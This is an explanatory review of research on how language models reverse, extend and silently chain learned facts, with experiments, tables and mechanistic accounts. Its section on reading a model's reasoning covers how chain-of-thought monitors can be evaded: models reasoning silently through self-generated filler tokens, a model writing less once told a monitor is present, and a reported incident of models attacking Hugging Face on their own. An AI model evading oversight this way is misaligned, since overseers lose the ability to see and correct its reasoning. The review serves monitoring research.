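Masked diffusion models avoid much of the problem by design. They write by filling in a text of blanks over several rounds, in any order, and they learn by recovering hidden words. Hiding the first word of "A is B" trains the model to recover A from a B that comes later. The reverse question asks for A when B comes earlier, so it is not obvious why the training should help. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain it for a model with one layer, in which the support that B gives to the answer A is

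α × Y(A, B)

Here Y(A, B) is a stored number that is the same wherever B appears, and α is the attention from the blank to B at B's current position. Training on the forward order increases Y(A, B), and the model uses the same number to answer the reverse question. In experiments, one-layer models trained only on the forward order answered 34–56% of reverse questions correctly, while comparable next-token models scored 0%. During forward-only training, a large diffusion model, LLaDA, also became more likely to give the right reverse answer.

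Jeon and colleagues leave open when such a model will reverse relations that should not be reversed, which was BERT's mistake.

### Extending true and false associations

Implication raises the same issue, because a model can learn a false rule as easily as a true one. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies implications that may change the object as well as the relation, as in "people who live in Paris speak French". Huang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on facts about 100 invented people, 20 for each of five cities. The training data gave everyone's city, but the language of only 4 people per city. The researchers then tested whether the models would extend the pattern to the other 16 in each city.

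They repeated this with four associations with no basis in reality. One matched each city with the wrong language, such as Paris with Mandarin. The others linked country of birth to programming language, profession to a disliked colour, and sport to taste in music.

The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. Five of the candidates are the cities (or countries, professions or sports), so a model that had learned only which kind of answer to give would guess among the other five and average 2.

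| Model | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

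All five models extended the true association almost perfectly, helped by having learned in pretraining which language people speak in each city. But 17 of the 20 scores for baseless associations are also better than 2, some by a wide margin. The exceptions are Qwen on two associations and Mistral on one. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each combination and reported the best result, so an ordinary fine-tuning run might produce weaker effects. They found the same tendency with real people's names when they paired birthplaces with sports at random, although the results for Llama 3 varied widely between runs.

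Huang and colleagues call the first column of scores generalization and the rest hallucination, and argue that one mechanism produces both. The models could not tell the two apart from the training data, where every rule had a support of 4 and a PCA confidence of 100%, in rule-mining terms. Someone who knew nothing about Brazil and met four Brazilians who all programmed in Assembly might also expect a fifth to do so. Only background knowledge shows that the rule is a coincidence, and these models did not use that knowledge reliably enough to reject it.

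### Why so few examples are enough

Huang and colleagues explain this with a one-layer model. To answer a question about a subject s and a relation r, the model scores each possible answer a by adding two numbers:

score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)

W is a table of weights with a row for each answer and a column for each subject and relation. Suppose the training data states that Mia lives in Paris and speaks French, but about Raul only that he lives in Paris. Leaving out the relations and setting each learned entry to 1, the part of the table that matters is:

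| | Mia | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | 1 | 1 |
| **French** | 1 | x |

Many values of x fit the training data, so the value the model learns depends on which solutions gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) tends to reach.

If the model stores W as a single table, gradient descent tends toward the solution whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. Here that sum is 3 + x², which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language.

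A real transformer, the usual design for language models, instead has two tables and multiplies them to get W. This factorized form can represent exactly the same facts, but gradient descent now favours the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values, and it tends to be small when the columns repeat one another. For this table it equals

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

which is about 2.24 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x = 1. The preferred solution is therefore the one in which Raul, like Mia, speaks French.

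In the general case, let m_train be the number of people in each group whose language the data states, and m_test the number whose language it leaves out. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected answer beats every other answer by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

on a scale where facts stated in training win by at least 1. With 4 and 16 people, the margin is at least 0.5. A single example is enough to make it positive, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the association is true of the world. In a simulation with one example per group, both forms of the model learned the training facts perfectly, but only the factorized one got the unstated conclusions right. The proof covers a single layer, so for large models it is a plausible explanation and not an established one.

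The same arithmetic shows why ordinary training does not reverse facts and why the identity bridge helps. Let the columns be the person in the question and the rows the answer:

| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer: Alice** | 0 | x |
| **Answer: Bob** | 1 | 0 |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" puts only a single 1 in the table. The nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model can't answer who Bob's wife is. The identity statements turn the two zeros into ones. Three of the four entries are now 1, as in the table for Mia and Raul, and the norm is again smallest when x = 1. Ma and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent in a one-layer model.

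### Testing for conclusions that should not follow

A test of any of these rules should always include conclusions that the model should not draw. Otherwise a model that applies a pattern everywhere looks the same as one that has learned where it holds. The simplest way is to pair each valid inference with a similar but invalid one:

| Rule | Should follow | Should not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Ann is married to Ben, so Ben is married to Ann. | Ann manages Ben, so Ben manages Ann. |
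| Inversion | Eva manages Ann, so Ann reports to Eva. | Eva manages Ann, so Eva reports to Ann. |
| Implication | Ann is the mother of Cleo, so Ann is a parent of Cleo. | Ben is a parent of Cleo, so Ben is the mother of Cleo. |
| Learned association | Raul lives in Paris, so Raul probably speaks French. | Raul was born in Brazil, so Raul programs in Assembly. |

If a model draws the conclusions in both columns about equally often, its correct answers are not evidence that it has learned the rule. If it draws the conclusions in neither column, the next step is to check whether it can recall the premises.

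The errors can also matter in their own right. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its staff records, and the few people recorded as failing a security check all happen to work in one office. The model may then treat everyone else in that office as having failed too.

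## Chaining separately learned facts: what models manage

Inferring where Ann works takes two facts, one about her and one about Orlo. The small BERT model of 2020 got almost no inferences of this kind right. Newer models can make some of them from memory, without writing out any steps. How often they succeed depends on the model, the facts and how the model learned them.

The bridge entity connects the two premises but does not appear in the question. For "Where is Ann's employer based?", the bridge entity is Orlo.

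### Right answers that involve no chaining

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without using the bridge entity, which researchers call a shortcut. Suppose a Lund newspaper often prints Ann's name in its running race results. Training on those pages links "Ann" to "Lund" directly, and the model can then answer "Lund" without knowing anything about Orlo, the bridge entity.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer by combining two facts: Johansson was born in 1984, and the United States hosted that year's Summer Olympics. But it can also answer correctly if it merely associates Johansson with the United States, or if it answers "the United States" whenever a question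 asks for a country.

They built a test that excludes both shortcuts as far as possible. They made questions from pairs of facts in Wikidata, then removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion public documents. These documents stood in for the training data of commercial models, which companies rarely publish. They also removed subjects whose names reveal the bridge entity, such as the University of Washington. This left 7,232 questions.

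A model's score is the share of two-hop questions it answers correctly, counting only those where it knows both single facts. The researchers dropped questions that the model still answered correctly with the subject removed, because it might have guessed. They also dropped answers that named the bridge entity first, because the model had then written out the intermediate step.

The two best of the 41 models scored as follows:

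| Bridge entity | Example | Questions in the test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The national anthem of a person's country of birth | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in a person's year of birth | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores mean little by themselves, because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity. With equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on countries because training text combines facts about countries more often. The remaining 91 questions had cities and universities as bridges and were too few for firm results. Unlike Ann's question, none of them had a company as the bridge.

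Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.6% to 92.8%, and the type of bridge entity made much less difference.

When Yang and colleagues assembled a similar mix of questions without the precautions against shortcuts, models scored about three times as high. They also found that for 85% of the questions in an older test, Compositional Celebrities, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training corpus.

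Their own filter could have missed documents that only the companies have, so for the country questions they also used Google Search to remove every pair that appeared together on any indexed page. Among the five models with enough questions left, the score fell by only about 3% of its previous value.

Better evidence comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published all of its training data. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which OLMo learned both facts at some point in training, no training sequence contained both the subject and the answer, and the model did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage. For 12 of these, it began to do so only after it had learned both facts, as expected if it was combining them.

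### Two invented facts

Researchers don't need to search training data when they use invented facts, which they call synthetic. Natural facts are real ones that the model learned in its general training.

The main experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* used 693 chains of three entities: a person, that person's spouse, and the city where the spouse was born. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. (The names are odd because the researchers wanted each to be a single token.)

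They split the chains into 450 for demonstration and 243 for testing:

| Question | 450 demonstration chains | 243 test chains |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Russ married to? | In training | In training |
| In which city was Hay born? | In training | In training |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? (with written reasoning) | In training | Test only |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? (immediate answer) | In training | Test only |

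Every question in the training data came in 30 paraphrases, for a total of

450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 examples

The demonstration chains gave the model examples of combining two facts, so that training would favor a general method. Each spouse belonged to only one chain, so the test consisted entirely of unseen-bridge questions, in which the bridge entity had not served as a bridge in any training example.

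The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on the test questions when they could reason in writing, but their immediate answers were no better than chance.

The researchers could check probabilities in the two open models, which gave the correct city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other test answers, so their wrong answers were not near misses. Leaving the demonstrations out of Llama's training data made no difference to its immediate answers, so the 450 demonstrations had apparently taught it nothing about silent chaining.

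Since the models knew both premises and could use them in writing, they failed at inference rather than recall. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on symbols and found a related limit. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions only where the second fact had already served as a second hop in training.

### Three conditions that help

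The same models can combine facts in easier conditions, the first of which is having both premises in the same training document. When each document stated Russ's marriage and then Hay's birthplace, Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. Inserting details about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts had little effect. Inserting facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, although the model still gave the correct city more probability than a random one.

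This may not count as chaining. If "Russ" and "Showing" appear in one document, next-token training can link them directly, as the newspaper linked Ann to Lund. Balesni, Korbak and Evans suggest this explanation themselves. Either way, the model can produce a fact that no document states, so overseers searching for sensitive conclusions should pay special attention to documents that contain both premises.

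The second condition is to put both premises in the prompt. Without any fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B could find and combine the right two facts when they were shuffled together with facts about ten other couples. But this ability takes a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests of models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave birth years for three people and linked three others to them by stating who was born in the same year as whom. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. None reliably did better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B is about the same size as the largest of these models, but Meta trained it on far more text.

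The third condition is that one of the two facts is natural. Here the researchers gave Llama 3 8B only the first fact of each chain, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created that language, or when it first came out, which the model could know only from pretraining. They made 17 small datasets of this kind, with about 20 invented facts each, and asked 63 types of question:

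- The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts.
- It knew about 65% of the natural facts.
- It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly with no written reasoning.

Assuming the model succeeded only where it knew the natural fact, it correctly answered about 30% of the questions it had the knowledge to answer. No earlier document could have linked an invented person to Scala's creator, so this is strong evidence that the model chained separately learned facts.

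The result surprised the researchers, and they could not explain it. They ruled out differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data, and use of paraphrases.

This third condition is also the most common one in practice. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records adds new facts to a model that already contains many natural ones. If the records state which supplier a secret project uses, and that supplier is known for making one thing, the model may be able to infer what the project needs.

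### Longer chains and newer models

When both facts are natural, newer models chain them much better than models from 2024 did, according to a test by Greenblatt. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) takes the results of that test as its starting point.

Each question in the test begins with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as the age at which someone died or the atomic number of an element. That number then leads to another fact, for example:

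- the element with that atomic number
- the state that was the first, second, third and so on to join the United States
- the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus that number

A two-hop question might ask which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Longer questions add steps, such as finding a state's motto or flower, or a prizewinner's date of birth.

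The test pairs unrelated facts, such as Tesla's age and the periodic table, because few web pages would discuss both. It does not check for documents that contain both the subject and the answer. Each type of question has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. Recalling the facts was not the obstacle, since Claude Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of them one at a time and, with written reasoning, answered 96.8% of the full questions.

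GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions when answering immediately. The table gives results for two newer models, with and without filler tokens. The prompt adds these tokens after the question, and they have no useful content. Here they are the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
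|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

All models scored at or near chance on four hops. The bridge entities in this test are mostly numbers, so they are more like the years that models failed on in 2024 than like the countries. But progress was uneven, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

Recalling several facts at once is easier for models than using one fact to find the next. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0% when asked for the sum of two numbers they had to recall. Their accuracy fell to 7.3% and 36.0% when they were asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds only one step. By contrast, when the prompt contained tables with all the facts needed and repeated the material, Opus 4.5 could follow two or three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of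 the time.

Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the test started the model's answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Gemini may still have reasoned sometimes without the service reporting it, and Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The model's poor results on four-hop questions make serious inflation less likely, since a model that was writing out its steps should have managed those too.

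Brauer and colleagues found the same effect of filler in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose developers had not used reinforcement learning to train them to reason in writing. One of their two-hop questions was what the last letter is in the name of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. These scores are not comparable with those above, because a letter is much easier to guess than a prizewinner. A row of dots worked about as well as counting. Filler before the question did not help, and a third large model, Qwen 3, gained only 4 points.

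The clearest sign of further progress is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An informal comparison put 24 prompts to Astra and to the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each, with instructions to answer at once. OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Four of the prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport, and the prompts differ only in how they identify the city:

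| The city is | Steps | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| the national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| the national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| the same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on each of the 24 prompts. The sample is small, and the four questions in the table share one answer, so a model biased toward that answer would score well on all four. But that bias alone would not explain why Astra's accuracy drops with each added step. Astra may also have skipped some steps, such as by going straight from "Ulm" to "Danube". Even so, the strongest models are no longer limited to two or three hops.

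### Writing the inferences into the training data

Developers can also remove the need for a model to chain facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, first measured how much better a model uses facts from its prompt than facts from fine-tuning. They replaced the words in a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects with nonsense, so that the model couldn't rely on knowledge from pretraining. "Dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes", and "mammals are warm-blooded" became "abmes are rony". The test included conclusions such as "gruds are rony", along with wrong options that were true of some other category.

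They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 short articles containing the premises and compared it with a model without this fine-tuning that had a sample of the same articles in its prompt. The fine-tuned model did worse on conclusions of this kind. On a separate set of 69 syllogisms, each with both premises in one training example, it scored above chance but again well below the model with the premises in its prompt.

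The researchers then had a model write the missing conclusions. They put the whole training set into a prompt, picked out one document, and asked for everything that followed from combining it with the rest. Gemini did much better after fine-tuning on both the original articles and these inferences, and in many cases it beat the model with the articles in its prompt. The gains were smallest for categories with only one fact in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues tested only this model, which is now old.

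The method turns a derivable fact into a stated one, so a model trained on the sentence "gruds are rony" only has to recall it. An overseer's list of target facts is therefore valid only for a particular set of training data. If a developer adds model-written text, that text may state some of the target facts, even if nobody intended it. Removing the original premises would then leave those conclusions in place.

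### What this means for reading a model's reasoning

Developers increasingly rely on reading what a model writes before it acts. Fortune (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened.

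For overseers who rely on this method, the results on chaining can be reassuring. Planning serious harm would presumably take many steps, each depending on the last. If a model fails after a few steps when answering immediately, it will need to write such a plan down, where a monitor can read it. Astra's drop from 100% to 20% over three added steps fits this view, as does the large gap between immediate answers and written reasoning in every test with natural facts.

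Overseers may also be able to detect reasoning steps that a model doesn't write out. Brauer and colleagues examined the internal states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 while the models processed filler tokens. Using another language model to help interpret what they found, they recovered the intermediate values, such as the name of a capital city, in 82–94% of cases. Their method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and they tested it only on tasks with simple, well-defined steps.

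There are also good reasons to worry. Models have quickly become better at silent chaining, from GPT-4 scoring just under 10% on two hops to Astra often succeeding on four or five steps. Adding meaningless filler to the prompt also nearly doubled Opus 4's accuracy on two hops. A model can produce the filler itself. Given examples to follow and told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, counting to 25 raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%, and a monitor reading the output would have seen only numbers.

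Tests using trivia questions may also underestimate how well models can reason silently in cases that matter for safety, because the questions connect facts that people rarely mention together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans point out that a model working out how to exploit a flaw in its training, or how to look safe in a test, might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt or know them very well. Silent reasoning works much better under those conditions.

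OpenAI's tests of Astra give some support to both views. According to Gizmodo, the system card OpenAI published with the model reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write much less. OpenAI adds that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

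How reliable a monitor is therefore depends on the length of the inference. A monitor is still likely to catch a long plan, but a model can draw a conclusion from two well-known facts without writing out its reasoning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans argue that researchers should stop using two-hop questions as a stand-in for dangerous reasoning and instead test monitors directly, by having one model attempt a harmful task while another reads its reasoning and tries to catch it.

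## Why chaining works or fails inside the network

Language models often fail to combine two facts in an immediate answer to a two-hop question, even when both facts are stored in their weights. Much of the difficulty seems to arise because the network has to identify the bridge entity, which links the two facts, before it can look up the second fact in a later layer. If only the earlier layers store that second fact, the network can no longer retrieve it.

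### One question, layer by layer

Consider the unfinished sentence "The home city of Ann's employer is". At every layer the model has a hidden state for each token, which is a list of numbers that the layer reads and updates. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Small networks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process each token's state separately, and they do much of the work of recalling facts. A model could chain the two facts like this:

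1. In the early layers, the state at "employer" comes to represent Orlo.
2. In the middle layers, attention copies this information to the last word, "is".
3. In the later layers, the model looks up where Orlo is based, and the state at "is" comes to represent Lund.

The last step can fail because the model identifies Orlo so late that few layers remain, or because the remaining layers don't store the fact that Orlo is based in Lund. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in an early layer is not automatically available in a later one.

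Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for these steps in six open models. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They read a hidden state by inserting it into another prompt that leads the model to describe an entity. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly.

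| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge entity readable from layer | Answer readable from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The bridge entity came first in every model, but it was readable at the end of "Imagine" in only 46–75% of these questions. In the others, the method may have missed it, or the models may have found the answer another way.

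Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. If the model failed because it identified the bridge entity too late, the entity should appear in later layers for these questions than for those it answered correctly. It did in four of the six models, by up to three layers, but it appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

Their stronger evidence comes from a method they call back-patching. They copied a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer and let the model continue from there, so that the state passed through the layers in between a second time. For 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. Some of these successes may be luck, because the researchers needed to know the answer to pick the right pair, and a model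 with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs to try. Still, in many of these failures the model seems to have had the facts but run out of suitable layers.

### Swapping Texas for California

A bridge entity may be readable inside the network but play no part in the answer. A better test is to change the bridge and see whether the answer changes too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

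They first built an approximate copy of the model that replaces its neurons with 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a little text, often text about a single concept such as Texas, so people can label it. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

The researchers then intervened in the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals.

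The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step. But the researchers also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route. So a model may both chain facts and use a shortcut to answer the same question.

This is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Dallas, Texas and Austin also appear together in many documents, so we can learn little from this example about facts that never appear together in a document.

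### Success after very long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on a random knowledge graph to control what it had seen. The graph had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and the training data stated all 40,000 facts. The researchers also included two-hop examples built from only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the other 5% only as single facts.

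After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training data but could answer at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions, even those built from the 95%. Most developers would have stopped there, but the researchers continued for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on questions built from the 95% rose to nearly 100%. Improvement this long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. Accuracy on questions built from the other 5% remained at zero even after 2 million steps.

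Each entity has 20 facts, so the bridge entity in those failed questions had almost certainly served as a bridge in training, but with other facts. The questions are therefore not quite unseen-bridge questions. The model could chain through an entity and still be unable to use one particular fact about it.

Wang and colleagues found the reason by tracing how hidden states affected the answer. The model identified the bridge entity in its lower five layers and retrieved the second fact in its upper layers. On the questions it failed, it still identified the right bridge entity, but its upper layers did not contain the second fact. Training had stored a fact in the upper layers only if some two-hop example used it as the second step.

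The researchers explain the late success by comparing how much a model has to store. In the main experiment there were 7.2 two-hop examples for each of the 38,000 facts that appeared in such examples. The two strategies then require:

memorising every example: 40,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 ≈ 314,000 items

chaining: at most 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 items

The model memorises first because that is quicker to learn. But training also includes weight decay, a constant pressure toward smaller weights, which eventually favours the solution that needs smaller weights. As expected from this explanation, the model succeeded sooner with stronger weight decay, and also with more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 examples per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy before it had finished learning the training data. Enlarging the whole graph while keeping the ratio of examples to facts fixed did not speed up success.

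### Why comparing is easier than chaining

Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of model to compare entities, as in "Is Ann younger than Ben?" The training data again stated all the individual facts, here each entity's value for 20 attributes, but left 10% of them out of the comparison examples. After long training, the model could also compare entities using the omitted facts.

Comparing Ann's age with Ben's takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other. The lower layers can retrieve both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only have to compare them. One stored copy of each fact is enough. The independence of the lookups may also explain why Claude Opus 4.5 was much better at adding two recalled numbers than at using the sum to find another fact. An overseer estimating the difficulty of an inference therefore needs to consider whether one lookup depends on another,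 as well as how many premises there are.

In a harder version, the researchers left 10% of the values out of training. For the entities with missing values, the model saw only a random sample of comparisons. It was then tested on comparing two of these entities with each other, and got 99.3% right, where guessing would give 33.3%. It had worked out most of the missing values, although no training example stated them.

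### Storing a fact twice

According to Wang and colleagues, a model needs one copy of a fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers to use the fact in both positions. Two studies from 2025 tested parts of this idea.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a small model on similar data but never used certain facts as the second step of a two-hop example. In Ann's case, the training data might use "Orlo is based in Lund" as the first step in finding the name of Lund's mayor, but never as the second step in finding where somebody's employer is based. The model consistently failed on new questions that needed one of these facts as the second step. It could still use the same fact as a first step, and its performance on other questions did not change.

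The first position in a chain is less demanding. After very long training, the model could start a chain with a fact it had seen only on its own, provided that the second fact had served as a second step in training. Ye and colleagues point out that the model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state after "Ann's employer" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "'s home city is". Learning where Ann works therefore shapes the state that a two-hop question starts from. However, the model could start chains this way only when 80% of the facts also appeared in two-hop examples, and not at 50% or 30%.

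The study also shows that a readable bridge entity is weak evidence that a model can chain facts. Early in training, the researchers could read the bridge from the hidden state 92% of the time, but the model could answer hardly any new two-hop questions.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured storage. They trained models with at most 15 million weights on up to 250,000 invented people, each with 17 relations to other people and 4 further properties, such as an employer. To answer every two-hop question, a model has to store, for each person:

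- 21 facts, if both steps can use the same copy
- 42 facts, if each step needs its own copy
- 17 × 21 = 357 answers, if it memorises every two-hop question separately

The researchers used the estimate of about 2 bits per weight to compare how much models of different sizes had learned. When models answered immediately, the results best fitted 42 facts. When they reasoned in writing first, the results were closer to 21, presumably because a model that has written down the bridge entity can reuse the same copy of a fact.

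This evidence is indirect. The models stored only about 1.6 bits per weight when they learned single facts, and the results for deeper models were less consistent. Johnston and colleagues also searched the hidden states for the bridge entity and found no clear difference between models that chained facts and models that had memorised the answers. Their tests with held-out facts support the idea of two copies. Without written reasoning, the models could use a fact only in positions where two-hop examples had used it. But this restriction also applied to the first position, where Ye and colleagues had found some transfer.

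The rule that a fact must have served as a second step, and the idea that a model stores it twice, are so far established only in small models trained on artificial data. Ye and colleagues describe their results as preliminary guidance for understanding large language models. If the rule also applies to large models, it would support Yang and colleagues' explanation of why those models chain facts through countries better than through years.

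### How a new fact connects to old ones

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B on new facts and asked it questions that combined each one with a real-world fact. In one set of questions, the new fact was the first step in the chain. For example, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and had to name the language that people in John Doe's city speak. In the other set, the new fact was the second step. The model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple.

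They divide the parts of the network that produce such an answer into three groups:

- Informative components store the new fact. Fine-tuning changes their weights in a way that matters for the answer.
- Upstream components come earlier and turn the question into something that retrieves the new fact, for example by getting from the temple to Tokyo.
- Downstream components come later and turn the new fact into the answer, for example by getting from Tokyo to Japanese.

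The model forms the upstream and downstream components during pretraining. Which layers must store the new fact depends on the fact's position in the chain. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning only some of OLMo's 32 layers. The table shows the correct answer's average rank among the options, where 0 is the top rank.

| Layers fine-tuned | Recalling the new fact | New fact first | New fact second |
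|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 only | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.1–9.2 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new fact perfectly in all three fine-tuned versions, but what it could infer from the fact depended on which layers the training had changed. A test of recall alone would not have revealed this difference. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all layers and so allows both kinds of inference, although Feng and colleagues found that it worked only at certain learning rates. A model that fails to make an inference after fine-tuning may therefore succeed with different training settings.

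They also investigated how a model acquires the upstream and downstream components. They hypothesise that this happens when the model trains on a conclusion whose premise it already knows. The model can then improve its prediction by learning to use the stored premise, as well as by memorising the conclusion.

To test this, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and randomly paired 20 cities with 20 animals. If Tokyo is paired with the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". The model learned both kinds of statement about 80 people. It then learned only the "dax" statements about 20 more people, and the researchers tested whether it could infer their animals. It did much better if the "dax" statements about the first 80 people had come before the "wug" statements, or been mixed in with them, than if all the "wug" statements had come first. The training data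 was the same in each case, and the model had learned all of it. The model still made a few correct inferences when the "wug" statements came first, which the hypothesis does not explain.

In a second test, they took the weight changes from learning the "wug" statements and added them to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the newly implied animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When they instead added the weight changes from a model that had learned the "wug" statements without the "dax" statements, the rank was 8.38. The first set of changes must therefore have included a reusable way of getting from a city to its animal. The order test and the added-weights test also gave supporting results in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

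### Does this explain the failure with two invented facts?

In the experiments by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine a synthetic fact with a natural one but not with another synthetic one. Feng and colleagues' account explains the successes well. When the model is fine-tuned on the fact that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, fine-tuning only has to add the link from the person to Scala, because the later layers can already get from Scala to its creator after pretraining.

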